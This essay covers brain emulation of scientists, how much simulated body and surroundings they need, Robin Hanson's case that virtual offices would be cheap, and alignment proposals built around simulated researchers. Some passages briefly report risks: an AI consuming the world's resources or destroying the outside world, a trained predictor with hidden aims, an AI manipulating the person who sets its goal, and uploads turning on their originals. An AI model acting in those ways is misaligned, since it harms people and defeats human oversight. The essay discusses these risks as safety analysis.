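# Running emulated researchers with stripped-down interfaces to cut compute cost

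## What an emulated researcher is and which parts of its world could be removed

Brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular person's brain as software. Nobody has done it for a human. The standard plan comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The plan is to scan one brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a computer. If the model is faithful enough, it should behave essentially as the original person would.

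Scanning a brain with present methods would destroy it. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice sharply enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software would then trace every neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a complete wiring map. To run the map as a simulation, modellers give each neuron and synapse an equation for how its state changes over time, and a computer applies all the equations repeatedly, typically in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules that govern them would be enough, even if nobody understood how the whole brain produces thought.

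An emulation reproduces the inner workings that produce a person's behaviour, not just the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. An emulation's surroundings matter for the same reason. A language model built from text loses nothing when it gets only text, but an emulated scientist would have a brain that had spent decades in a body, and would react to an empty room, or to no room at all, as that scientist would.

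An emulated researcher is a brain emulation of a scientist, run to do research, often on making AI safe. The operator is the person or organisation that pays for the hardware and decides what surroundings the emulation gets. Much of the appeal is that an operator could make a thousand copies of one good scientist. But every copy uses computing power, and an operator might hope to save some of it by simulating the body and its surroundings crudely.

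### How far the field has got

Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, and the adult fruit fly brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, has also been fully mapped. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. At current speeds, scanning a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

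The checking is quickly getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an AI system, PATHFINDER, that raised the throughput of checking 84-fold on high-quality images, so a mouse map may take less time than the further 10 to 15 years in an estimate reported by MIT's McGovern Institute. But a map isn't yet enough to run a brain, because researchers cannot reliably infer from the wiring how a circuit behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues also think that recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be possible.

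Large brain simulations and "digital twins" can make the field look further along than it is. In a feasibility test described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Lu and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion model neurons, about as many as a human brain has. They took its connections from brain-imaging statistics, so it didn't reproduce any real person's wiring, and it ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Stanford University announced a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Even the highest-resolution functional MRI blends the activity of hundreds to thousands of neurons into each measurement, so the model would imitate brain activity without reproducing any one brain's workings.

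Any claim about life inside a human emulation is therefore an inference from engineering, models of much smaller animals, or what living people are like.

### Why a brain model needs a body and a world

Sandberg and Bostrom add two more programs to the brain model. The body simulation turns the brain's motor signals into movement and sends back bodily sensations, such as the stretch of a muscle or the position of an arm. The environment simulation supplies the world that the simulated body sees, hears and touches, and it responds to what the body does, so a door opens when the body pushes it. A robot in the real world could do both jobs. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) includes "an adequate virtual or real embodiment" in its one-sentence definition of the technology.

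The body also affects the brain chemically. Blood carries nutrients, hormones and dissolved gases, most of which a person notices only indirectly, as hunger or thirst. An emulation needs some model of this chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to be simple compared with the brain model, because it would track at most a few thousand compounds, whose levels mostly change no faster than once a second.

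Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a small working example, a fruit fly brain model that steers a simulated fly. When a virtual leg touches sugar, software activates the matching taste neurons in the brain model. The model computes a response, and other software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converts their activity into simple instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers trained to imitate real flies carry out those instructions by moving the body's 87 joints. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

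Eon Systems openly acknowledges its shortcuts. A real fly has more than a thousand of those outgoing neurons. The team set by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect behaviour such as turning speed. The simulation included vision, but it hardly influenced behaviour, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. Some coverage nonetheless called the result an uploaded fly. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* disputed that description, as did *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, which questions how the brain model could control a body without a modelled spinal cord.

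*The digital sphinx*, a paper reviewed by the journal eLife, connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained the software between them to produce the leg movements of walking. If a worm's brain model can be made to walk like a fly this way, lifelike walking is weak evidence that a brain model is good, because the trained software may be producing the movements. The same doubt would apply to an emulated researcher whose answers came through a trained decoder, since the decoder might account for much of their fluency.

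How good do the body and the world have to be? Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two standards for each:

- An adequate body simulation gives the emulation enough information, and of the right kind, to function and act. A convincing one feels nearly or exactly like the original body.
- An adequate environment simulation gives enough input to activate the brain and let it interact, so that observers can evaluate its state and function. In a convincing one, the person would find it hard or impossible to tell the surroundings from reality.

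The adequate environment is a standard for testing emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the graphics engines of 2008 games, or a virtual world like Second Life, might already meet it for "testing and development". Getting years of original research from an emulation is a more demanding use, and the roadmap suggests that long-term mental well-being might require convincing surroundings.

However, a simulated world can be convincing without being accurate. People miss a 20% change in an object's length when they aren't paying direct attention, and a 3% change even when they are. Sandberg and Bostrom also doubt that anyone needs to simulate the pain of inflammation. So an operator could cut quite a lot of detail before the emulated researcher noticed anything. The dispute is about what happens when the cuts go far enough to be noticed.

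It is also unsettled whether the emulation should get a copy of the original person's body or a generic one, and Zanichelli and colleagues give arguments for each. A person's motor skills fit the limbs and muscles they learned with, and hormones affect temperament, which favours a copy. But people who lose limbs or hear through artificial cochleas remain themselves, which suggests that a generic body would be enough if the emulated brain can adapt to it.

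### From a full world down to bare text

An operator could choose from several designs that fall between a convincing simulated world and a stream of words. These designs differ in what the emulated person perceives and in what passes between that person and the outside.

| Interface | What the emulated person perceives | What passes to and from the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing body and world | All the senses, at a quality hard to tell from life | Speech, video, documents, visitors |
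| Virtual office | A simplified body, furniture, screens and usually colleagues | Speech, video, documents |
| Sight and sound only | A place to look at and listen to, with little or no touch, smell or taste | Speech, video, documents |
| Text link | A simulated body and room | Text |
| Text-only interface | Text, and nothing or nearly nothing else | Text |

Replacing a convincing world with a virtual office mostly removes variety and fine detail. An operator might drop food early, for example, because a researcher could do without it more easily than without a desk. Taste has only a handful of receptor types, but the experience of eating combines taste, smell and texture, and Sandberg and Bostrom think simulating it might need an especially fine-grained physical model of the contents of the mouth.

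An emulated researcher with only sight and sound would lose most of what a person normally feels through the skin, but it could keep some bodily sense. The signals for limb position come from the body simulation, not the environment, so an operator could keep them while leaving out the texture of every surface in the room.

A text link and a text-only interface give the researcher very different experiences, though discussions often blur them because the outside world sees only messages in both cases. A researcher on a text link sits in a room, reads a question on a screen, and can get up and pace before typing an answer. The room is still there between messages. With a text-only interface, the researcher has no surroundings, only words to read and answer, and experiences almost nothing when no words are coming in.

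The difference matters for cost as well as for welfare. A text link narrows the channel to the outside, which might help with security or record-keeping, but it saves little computing power because the operator still has to simulate the room. Of the two, only a text-only interface removes the room. Evidence that people can do good work by letter or e-mail applies only to the text link, because those people all had bodies and physical surroundings.

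### Why some body always remains

People learn language through the ears and eyes, or through the fingertips in the case of Braille. Written words reach the rest of the brain as patterns of activity from the retina, so even a text-only interface has to produce those patterns. Only a small central patch of the retina sees sharply enough to read, so the brain sends motor commands that make the eyes jump along each line, and each jump changes the image. An operator therefore needs simulated eyes, simulated eye muscles and a feedback loop between them to show an emulated researcher even a single sentence.

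The operator might be able to skip the eyes and write meaning straight into the cortex. In living people access is a serious obstacle, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the ability to stimulate chosen single neurons as "severely limited". An emulation removes that obstacle because the state of every neuron is a number in memory that the operator can overwrite. But the operator still has to know which numbers to write, since signals that enter the brain model directly have to make sense as neural signals, as Sandberg and Bostrom note. Researchers recording from three people found single neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to particular word meanings, and the activity of those neurons also shifted with the context of the sentence. Composing the pattern for a paragraph of technical argument in one particular brain would require much more knowledge than this.

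Working emulations might eventually change this. An operator could run an emulation with simulated eyes, record every neuron while the emulated person read thousands of pages, and look for regularities in the recordings.

Getting answers out raises a similar problem, because thoughts leave the brain as motor signals that normally drive the mouth or hands. Scanning the brain without the spinal cord would lose some of the control the person learned over a lifetime. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that adapting to a generic replacement cord could take months of experienced time, during which the simulated body would be essentially paralysed. They would rather include the cord, which has about 13.5 million neurons and adds a negligible load. Another option is to read the signals in the brain. People with quadriplegia can use Neuralink's brain implant to move a computer cursor at up to 8 bits per second,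 but they still have to steer the cursor and watch where it goes.

The most minimal design anyone could currently specify keeps at least one working sense, the muscles that serve it, some route for motor signals, and a steady supply of simulated body chemistry. Everything else, including touch, smell, weather, a window, a face, and the room, is a candidate for removal.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that sensory or motor deprivation impairs intellect and perception within days, so even an operator who cares only about results has a reason not to remove too much of an emulated researcher's body and environment. Whether the operator would stop in time depends partly on how soon the damage shows in the work and partly on how much computing the cuts would save. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the body and environment together to need only a fraction of the computing that the brain does, which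 would limit the savings.

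## Robin Hanson's case that comfortable virtual offices would be cheap

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects emulated workers to be poor because copying would push their wages down to roughly the cost of the computers they run on. He still expects them to be comfortable, since pleasant simulated surroundings would add very little to that cost. If Hanson is right, replacing an emulated researcher's office with a bare text terminal would save almost nothing.

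Hanson's argument is economic and isn't based on measurements of emulations. He assumes that emulations exist and are cheap to make, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies textbook economics to that scenario. He doesn't claim much certainty. He expects the analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% whether or not they do, according to a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Hanson's book on the subject.

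### Why wages would fall to the cost of hardware

The main idea goes back to Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which predicted that fast, cheap copying of minds would make wages fall even as total wealth rose. Skilled people are scarce today because they can't be produced as quickly as machines, and emulations would end that scarcity. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson described training one worker and then making millions of copies who could do the same job. An employer would then have little reason to pay any worker much more than it costs to run another copy.

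In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that the wage for each type of job would fall to the sum of:

- the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one emulated brain
- the cost of training an emulation for the job, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job

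The cost of training a worker nearly disappears when it is spread over many copies. If training one worker costs as much as twenty years of hardware, sharing that cost among a million copies adds about ten minutes of hardware time per copy. Competition then reduces how much workers earn above their running costs. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that once emulations of 1,000 different people are competing for jobs, and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

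Hanson's forecast assumes that employers need emulations because other software can't do the work. He told io9 that, at the pace he had seen, AI would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas. AI has advanced far faster than he expected, so the labour market he describes may never arrive. His claim about surroundings could still be right, because it only compares the cost of running a brain with that of simulating the room around it.

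### Poor workers in pleasant rooms

In the 2012 talk, Hanson guessed that about 80% of emulations' work would be office work, done at a comfortable virtual desk. The other 20% would be physical work, for which emulations would control machines like their own bodies, as drivers do with cars. Nearly everyone would spend their leisure in virtual reality.

The workplaces would be plainer than the places people go to relax. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes leisure worlds of "spectacular comfort, beauty, and artistry", but says offices mustn't be too distracting. The real buildings would be grim, but the emulated people would rarely need to look at them. Hanson imagines dense, hot cities of computer hardware, with cooling pipes taking up about half the volume and perhaps carrying out water close to boiling.

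Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, quotes Hanson's prediction that emulations in virtual reality will never experience hunger, disease or intense pain, or see or touch grime. Among biological people, these things go with poverty because food, medicine and cleaning cost money. An emulation doesn't need food and would feel hungry only if its simulated body sent hunger signals, so an operator can leave the body's chemistry in a well-fed state. This is the most convincing part of Hanson's case because the pleasant option also takes less work.

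According to Reason, Hanson also expects shared spaces to look recognisably like offices, bedrooms, bars and parks, so that they evoke the behaviour people consider appropriate there. He assumes brains would still be too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an emulated one beyond a limited set of tweaks, so operators couldn't build a scientist who had no use for a room.

Hanson thinks active, intelligent background characters are one luxury that would usually be too expensive for virtual worlds, presumably because a character who can hold an intelligent conversation needs something close to another brain. The colleagues in his offices are therefore other emulated workers, whose work covers the cost of running them. Employers would often copy whole teams together, so that each copy keeps its friends. A project that runs one emulated scientist alone would have to pay for a second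 brain to provide the same company. Chatbots have weakened this point since 2016, at least for casual conversation, though a chatbot may not be much of a substitute for a colleague of twenty years.

Sharing a virtual room also limits where the hardware can go, because signals must pass between people's computers faster than they can notice the delay. At ordinary human speed, they could be anywhere on Earth. In the 2012 talk, Hanson calculated that emulations running 16 times faster than a human would have to be within about 1,000 kilometres of each other, and those running 256 times faster within about 60 kilometres. Faster workers would therefore crowd into city centres, where space costs more. For a research team run at very high speed, sharing an office might add more to costs through location than through graphics.

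### The hut and the mansion

The most detailed argument over these costs took place on the forum LessWrong before the book came out, in a thread titled *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*. A commenter who had taken notes on the video objected to Hanson's claim that luxurious virtual environments would be common. The commenter argued that if wages fall to the cost of running another copy, luxury has to be cheap relative to that very low wage, not just in absolute terms.

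The commenter doubted that comfortable virtual offices would be cheap. Video games already need specialised graphics chips, even though much of what they draw never changes, and they still fall far short of luxury. *Crysis* was famous for its graphics, but being imprisoned in it would be very unpleasant. Artwork and other demands had also pushed the cost of producing a big game into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

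The same commenter then offered Hanson a better argument. A luxurious environment might need terabytes of artwork and a lot of rendering, but if all of that came to 1% or less of the cost of emulating a mind, it could plausibly pay for itself by making the person 1% more productive. The commenter added that this might not last, because selection could eventually produce workers who didn't need or want nice surroundings.

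The reply appears to be Hanson's own, since its writer mentions saving other topics for "another book". He argues that most of what makes the physical world luxurious or impoverished has little to do with the cost of simulating it: "A dirty smelly hut is just as expensive to simulate as a vast mansion." He adds that operators might spend an extra 0.1% of the cost of computing the brain on virtual reality if that raised productivity by more than 0.1%.

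The hut comparison works because the cost of a real building depends on land, stone and labour, while the compute needed to render a virtual one depends on how many surfaces, lights and moving objects are in view and how finely the program draws them. A marble floor takes about as much compute to draw as a dirt floor, and the hut might even take more, since straw, smoke and flies are harder to simulate than a smooth white wall. So an operator can't save money by giving emulated researchers squalid housing.

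To judge the 0.1% remark, suppose an operator runs 1,000 emulated researchers and could improve their offices for 0.1% of what their brains cost to run. The same money would pay for one more researcher, so the improvement is worth buying if 1,000 researchers in the better offices get more done than 1,001 in the old ones. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours a day, so a 0.1% gain equals about 43 seconds of work a day. Mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute, according to a figure from the book quoted in *Book Review*, so an office that left researchers as fresh as if they had worked one minute less would roughly pay for itself.

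That is a very low standard, and a stripped-down office could easily fail to meet it. But the remark gives operators a reason to buy comfort only if it raises output. If a better office made the researchers happier but no more productive, the operator would be better off hiring the extra researcher.

### Mansions that feel slightly wrong

A commenter in the same LessWrong thread accepted that a virtual mansion costs no more than a hut, but argued that detail would become the luxury. Emulations without much money would live in "palatial mansions that just don't look/feel/sound/smell quite right", and would find this unpleasant.

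Hanson apparently replied that very high detail is expensive for anything, whether a hut or a mansion, but that he saw no clear reason to think the detail available for, say, 0.1% of the cost of running a brain would usually be unpleasant or disturbing. The critic then conceded, explaining that their intuitions had come from the beginning of *Permutation City*, a Greg Egan novel in which emulated people keep killing themselves. The exchange left the question open, because a novel is poor evidence that cheap surroundings would be unbearable and Hanson hadn't offered any evidence that they would be fine.

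A commenter then asked how a mansion with hundreds of rooms could take the same computing power as a one-room hut. The answer was that a person is in only one room at a time, so the computer needs to simulate only that room in detail. Another commenter asked jokingly whether the future would be full of winding passages to stop people seeing from one room into the next. Games do use layouts like this, and the saving does depend on walls blocking the view. It is greater for an office with a closed door than for a park or a plaza, where a person can see a long way in every direction, though even there distant objects need much less detail than near ones.

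The last objection was that someone has to design and store all the rooms, and that even the most expensive games can't offer endless space. An operator pays for rendering every second for every emulation, but pays for the design only once. Hanson's treatment of training costs would apply here too. If a building costs $300 million to design and a million emulations use it, each one's share is $300. For a project with only a thousand emulated researchers, the share would be $300,000, so a small project would probably use a building that someone else had already designed.

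### How much detail a mind needs

Hanson's hut comparison changes what a room looks like but keeps its level of detail fixed. He is right on those terms, so emulated people needn't live in anything that looks like poverty. But the comparison doesn't help an operator decide how much detail to provide. If the surroundings a mind needs to stay healthy and productive take 0.1% of the computing power used to run its brain, almost everyone can have them. If they take 30%, an emulation on a near-subsistence wage might well end up in a mansion that seems slightly wrong for lack of detail. Hanson gave 0.1% in his reply as an example of a budget, and nobody in the thread worked out how much detail it would provide.

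Hanson was more definite in an online exchange after the book came out, where he put the cost of a virtual reality that people can't ordinarily tell from the real thing at under 1% of the cost of running their minds. If that is correct, even the poorest emulation could afford a convincing mansion instead of a slightly wrong one. *The Age of Em* seems to rely on something similar. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality while they are inside. This helps to keep them loyal, because in an unusual situation they will suspect that it might be a test. The figure of under 1% is still an assertion, and checking it requires estimates of how much computation brains, bodies and worlds take.

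In the same exchange, Hanson suggested a way to handle errors in a simulated world's physics. Only a tiny fraction of people would ever notice one, and when someone did, the operator could go back to an earlier saved state, fix the problem, and run the person again. This might work for rare glitches, but it wouldn't help someone who finds the whole room flat and lifeless, because the room would have been that way from the start.

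Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, had made a similar case for virtual abundance on Econlib (2009). He asked who would care whether a simulation was accurate down to the microscopic level. Probably very few people would, and an office worker doesn't need accurate molecules. But his argument depended on people accepting "vivid virtual goods" as substitutes for real ones, and the critic who worried about the slightly wrong mansion doubted that they would.

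The comparison also works better for some luxuries than for others. A view of the sea needn't take much more computing power than a view of a car park. *Book Review* includes gluttonous feasts among the luxuries that emulations could conjure out of nothing, but eating is hard to simulate, so a feast takes more compute than a skipped meal. A hot bath or a swim probably would too, because both involve moving water and touch over the whole skin. Hanson's emulations could do without most of this. In the 2012 talk, Hanson counted not having to eat or clean much among the ways in which their lives would be nicer than ours, though people who enjoy eating might disagree.

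Video games are the closest thing to evidence in the LessWrong exchange, but they only weakly support either side. Modest hardware can produce sights and sounds that people happily pay for. But players can stop when they choose, and they have physical comforts such as a chair and a kitchen outside the game. An emulated researcher would have only the virtual environment, possibly for years.

### Comfortable rooms and hard lives

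Several of Hanson's critics would accept that the rooms could be pleasant but still object to the life he describes. James Hughes, a sociologist who debated him in 2006, called the upload economy "universal immiseration, but this time in the Matrix" in their published exchange (Hanson and Hughes). Cheap virtual comfort doesn't answer this complaint, because a person in a beautiful room can still have little time, security or control over their own life.

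Time is probably the most serious shortage. *Book Review* grants that a world of free luxuries is a good place to live on a subsistence wage, but warns that such wages might leave emulations with little or no leisure. Hanson's own numbers support this worry. He told io9 that someone who works eight hours and then rests for sixteen uses three times as much hardware per hour of work as a short-lived copy, which starts fresh, works for eight hours and then ends. An operator looking for savings would therefore cut rest first, since that would save up to two-thirds of the hardware bill, while removing the whole virtual office would save less than 1% if Hanson is right about what it costs.

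Hanson thinks most emulations would accept the ending of short-lived copies and see it as something like forgetting an afternoon. The reviewer for Reason wasn't persuaded and saw a huge potential source of conflict, since each copy would be a fully aware person with its own identity. Pleasant surroundings probably wouldn't do much to calm a copy that didn't want to end.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also predicts that fierce competition will favour simple functionality over variety in products and bring more punishment at work. This fits poorly with the spectacular leisure worlds he describes, since it isn't obvious why virtual rooms would escape the same pressure. Hanson's best reply would be that rooms cost too little for anyone to bother cutting that expense, which again depends on their being as cheap as he thinks.

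On Econlib in 2016, Caplan objected that employers would choose robot-like people to emulate, which made it silly to discuss emulations' love lives and religion. Such people might not mind a bare room, in which case a nicer one wouldn't raise their output by even 0.1%. Hanson instead thinks the most productive emulations would tend to be married, religious, agreeable and extraverted, and people like that would presumably miss company and a decent place to meet. But in the 2012 talk, he also said that firms would pick people who adapt well to the new conditions, which partly agrees with Caplan's view.

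Both describe an economy that can choose its workers from billions of people. A project that needs emulated researchers in a specialised field would have far fewer candidates. If only a handful of scientists can do the work, the operator has to accept whatever needs they have, perhaps including a strong dislike of virtual rooms with slightly inaccurate smells.

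## Alignment proposals that reach a simulated researcher mainly through text

A project in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, might have only a handful of scientists to copy. Several alignment proposals rely on a simulated researcher who exchanges little but text with the outside. If their inventors chose text to save computing power, these proposals would be precedents for stripping down an interface for that purpose. Nobody has built any of these systems, so the evidence is limited to what the inventors wrote about their designs and how critics replied, mostly on forums.

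### People who exist only in a definition

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a way to give a powerful AI a goal before anyone has worked out exactly what people value. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a goal through a process that would find it, instead of writing the goal down. In Christiano's version, the process is one person thinking for a very long time with a very good computer. The definition has three parts:

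- H, a mathematical description of a particular human brain
- T, a mathematical description of a computer with unlimited speed and memory
- U, the number that H would eventually produce after working with T

The AI's goal is to maximize U. The person inside the definition could use T to simulate the AI, watch how it reasons, and settle on a high number if it behaves well. Nobody could calculate U directly, so the AI would have to act on its best guesses. It could be fairly sure, for example, that torturing people would lower U. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

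Whoever writes the definition decides what this person perceives. A simple choice would be a room with a computer terminal that gives access to T. The person would stay there for as long as the problem took, and Christiano's informal example was a hundred years. In his LessWrong summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, he explains that such a long stay is appealing because people who face a possible catastrophe can concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

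Christiano also proposed a way to specify H without brain emulation, which might not exist when the definition is needed. Experimenters would put a living person in a box, record the inputs and outputs, and define H as the simplest model that fits the record, meaning roughly the shortest computer program. With enough data, that program might be an emulation of the person. Nobody would have to find the program, because the definition only needs to specify it.

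*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described ways this kind of definition could fail. The shortest program might describe a whole universe with the person somewhere inside it. A more powerful agent simulating the person might also tamper with the answers. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano writes that Bostrom called the boxed-person idea the "crypt", that later ideas had mostly replaced it, and that the box "was never necessary".

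Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), uses an ordinary day at a computer instead of a sealed room:

1. The user's computer generates a large file of random data, a gigabyte in one version, and shows it to the user.
2. The user thinks for a day and sends back a text file. The AI does nothing until the file arrives.
3. The AI then pursues whatever goal the user would have sent back if the first file had contained a request for a goal.

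The gigabyte of random data identifies one person on one day, because the same data is very unlikely to occur anywhere else. Leake and Persson wrote the scheme out mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, for the alignment organisation Orthogonal.

The imagined user has a body and a real room, and can go out for a walk. One day is far too short to define human values, so the user can leave notes for another imagined run of the same day. In that run, the user starts with the original memories and learns about earlier attempts only from the notes. The chain could run to millions of days before one produces a finished answer.

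A one-gigabyte file for passing on notes holds about a billion letters, but someone who reads 250 words a minute for ten hours gets through only about 150,000 words, or less than a thousandth of the file. The length of the day therefore limits the user much more than the size of the file. Leake partly addresses this by letting the file contain software, which the user could improve on each imagined day and use to find what matters.

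### Whether the AI would have to run anyone

Christiano and Leake both define a person mathematically, and neither definition requires running that person on a computer. An AI could reason about what someone would conclude without simulating every thought, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number without writing out all its digits.

This also answers one of the blunter criticisms in *formalizing value extrapolation*. A commenter compared relying on uploads to building a city on the Moon to solve global warming, and thought that people outside the simulation should solve the problem themselves. The reply was that the plan needs neither uploads nor an enormous computer at the start, because programmers could give the goal to a self-improving AI that begins on weak hardware.

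Other commenters doubted that reasoning alone would be enough. One warned that the AI might in practice have to run the program, and might "eat the universe" for the computing power. Another found it implausible that an AI starting with roughly the computing power of an ordinary emulation, within a factor of a hundred, could derive a usable model of a human from raw brain-imaging data. Christiano suggested that the AI could use people's existing models of one another, or simply ask. His critic replied that people can't yet formally define a word like "torture", so it wasn't clear what the AI would ask or how anyone could answer.

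QACI lets the AI choose whether to make rough guesses about the user or simulate the user in detail. Detailed simulation might create a conscious person for every imagined day. Leake hoped that an AI with the right goal would take this into account, and suggested saving these people, or recomputing them later, so that they could live on. If Leake were the user, Leake would probably accept the deletion of these simulated copies for a better chance of saving the world.

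In one variant from the LessWrong thread, which would definitely involve running people, an AI would simulate a team of emulated researchers before ordinary brain emulation became available, then hand control to whatever the team produced. The proposer admitted that the AI might destroy the outside world in the meantime, since it wouldn't yet have human values to guide it.

If the AI only reasons about the person, without running a simulation, there is no interface to spend compute on and nobody who could suffer from a bad one.

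### Researchers an operator would run

David Dalrymple's 2023 plan was to scan the brains of alignment researchers, upload them and run them faster than real time. He discussed it with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart in the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. The dialogue's organiser saw uploading as an alternative to slowing down AI or making researchers more productive, and thought an upload might be easier to trust than a language model. Given unlimited funding, Dalrymple hoped for human uploads before 2040.

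The participants mostly discuss how to scan a brain well enough to upload it. They don't specify a body or a room for the upload, or propose a text terminal. Dalrymple estimated that imaging one expanded human brain in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. X-ray machines might do it for about $3 billion if researchers could infer enough about a neuron's membrane proteins from its shape.

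One limitation they list does affect an upload's life. If the software doesn't reproduce how synapses change with experience, the upload might resemble H.M., a famous patient who couldn't form lasting new memories. Such a researcher would depend on written notes, as Leake's imagined user does, and might not recognize a room it had been in an hour earlier. One commenter suspected that an upload like this could do only familiar tasks, not ones that required real thinking.

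The 2025 essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes a way to get something like an upload without scanning a whole brain. A model would learn to predict a person's actions from recordings of their brain and body. The trainers would gradually supply older recordings, so that the model had to predict the person's choices instead of reading them off. The hope is that the model would come to simulate the person, and that the simulation would still behave like them on new tasks.

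The essay assumes that an emulation's basic needs include "a comfortable virtual environment" and secure hardware. If these needs are met, the author expects a typical emulation to care at least a little about its original and try to protect that person. The argument for safety therefore depends partly on the emulation's comfort. The author warns that an emulation might turn against its original if the original forced it to work constantly for no reward.

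This training might not produce a person. The essay discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that predicting someone can take more intelligence than being that person, much as an alien actress would need to be very clever to play a human perfectly. The training might then produce a capable predictor with aims of its own. Such a system might have no use for a comfortable room, but the main reason for trusting an upload wouldn't apply to it. The author accepts the argument but thinks the problem is solvable, partly because detailed brain recordings would make the predictions easier.

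### Waiting for a reply at high speed

A faster upload experiences a slower outside world. At 1,000 times human speed, an hour outside lasts 1,000 hours inside, which is about 42 days. The same arithmetic gives the following waits, leaving aside whether any hardware could run a brain this fast:

| Speed | One-minute reply | One-hour reply | One-day reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 days | 100 days |
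| 1,000 times | 17 hours | 42 days | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 times | 7 days | 14 months | 27 years |

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* mentions speeding up research by a factor of 100. At that speed, an hour's wait is tolerable for anyone with other work to do. Its author concedes that running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything else could eventually drive the upload insane, but thinks a competent plan would avoid this.

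Ordinary conversation with the outside becomes impractical well before a researcher runs at 10,000 times human speed. At 1,000 times, a researcher listening to someone who speaks 150 words a minute would hear one word about every seven minutes. The operator could record the speech and play it back at a pace that sounds normal to the researcher, but the researcher would still have to wait for the recording. In practice, contact would consist of finished messages, which could include recorded video as easily as text. High speed therefore doesn't require a text terminal, even though it rules out live contact.

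People outside the simulation would be unable to keep up with what the researchers write. A researcher running at 1,000 times normal speed and writing 1,000 words per simulated hour would produce a million words per hour of outside time. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need almost three days without sleep to read them. A team of uploads at this speed would therefore have to do most of its own reviewing.

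The operator could avoid the wait by pausing the emulation when it sends a question and restarting it when the answer arrives. The researcher wouldn't experience the gap. If the operator had other uses for the hardware, pausing would save all the compute needed to run the brain during that hour, while removing the room would save only the interface's share. But the researcher would lose 42 days of possible work, which matters if the goal is speed.

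### Why the channel is narrow

None of these proposals uses a narrow channel to save computing power. Christiano's definition gives the person an unlimited computer. When a commenter in the LessWrong thread asked about programs that never finish, Christiano suggested a safeguard that would let the person run anything that took less than, say, a million years. He added that he ultimately wanted the person to be able to run programs that need any amount of computation.

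QACI could take more computing than a virtual office if the AI simulated the scenario in detail. Although the interface is only a text file, the user still has ordinary surroundings, and their answer might depend on the weather, a phone call or a walk outside. An accurate prediction could therefore require modelling much more than one room. The AI would decide how much detail was worth simulating.

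The 2025 essay predicts that emulations will be less computationally efficient than large AI models and calls the difference an "alignment tax". It suggests reducing this tax by letting emulations write their own software tools and become more rational, but doesn't suggest giving them worse surroundings.

Christiano wanted a simple channel mainly because it is easy to define. A commenter feared that specifying an ideal computer might be as hard as building a safe AI, because the computer mustn't manipulate the person who uses it. Christiano answered that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, would be enough if it had an input tape, as would a formal description of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. Defining a Turing machine takes about a page of mathematics, far less than defining a colleague's face and voice would take.

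A narrow channel also helps keep the AI from influencing the person whose judgement sets its goal. A commenter in the same thread described this as the reverse of keeping an AI in a box, since the person is inside and the AI has to stay out. On this view, the simulated person should receive no input from the AI and send out a result without knowing how the AI will respond. Leake's proposal gets similar protection from timing, because the user's day comes before the AI starts working towards its goal, so nothing the AI does later can change what the user was like that day.

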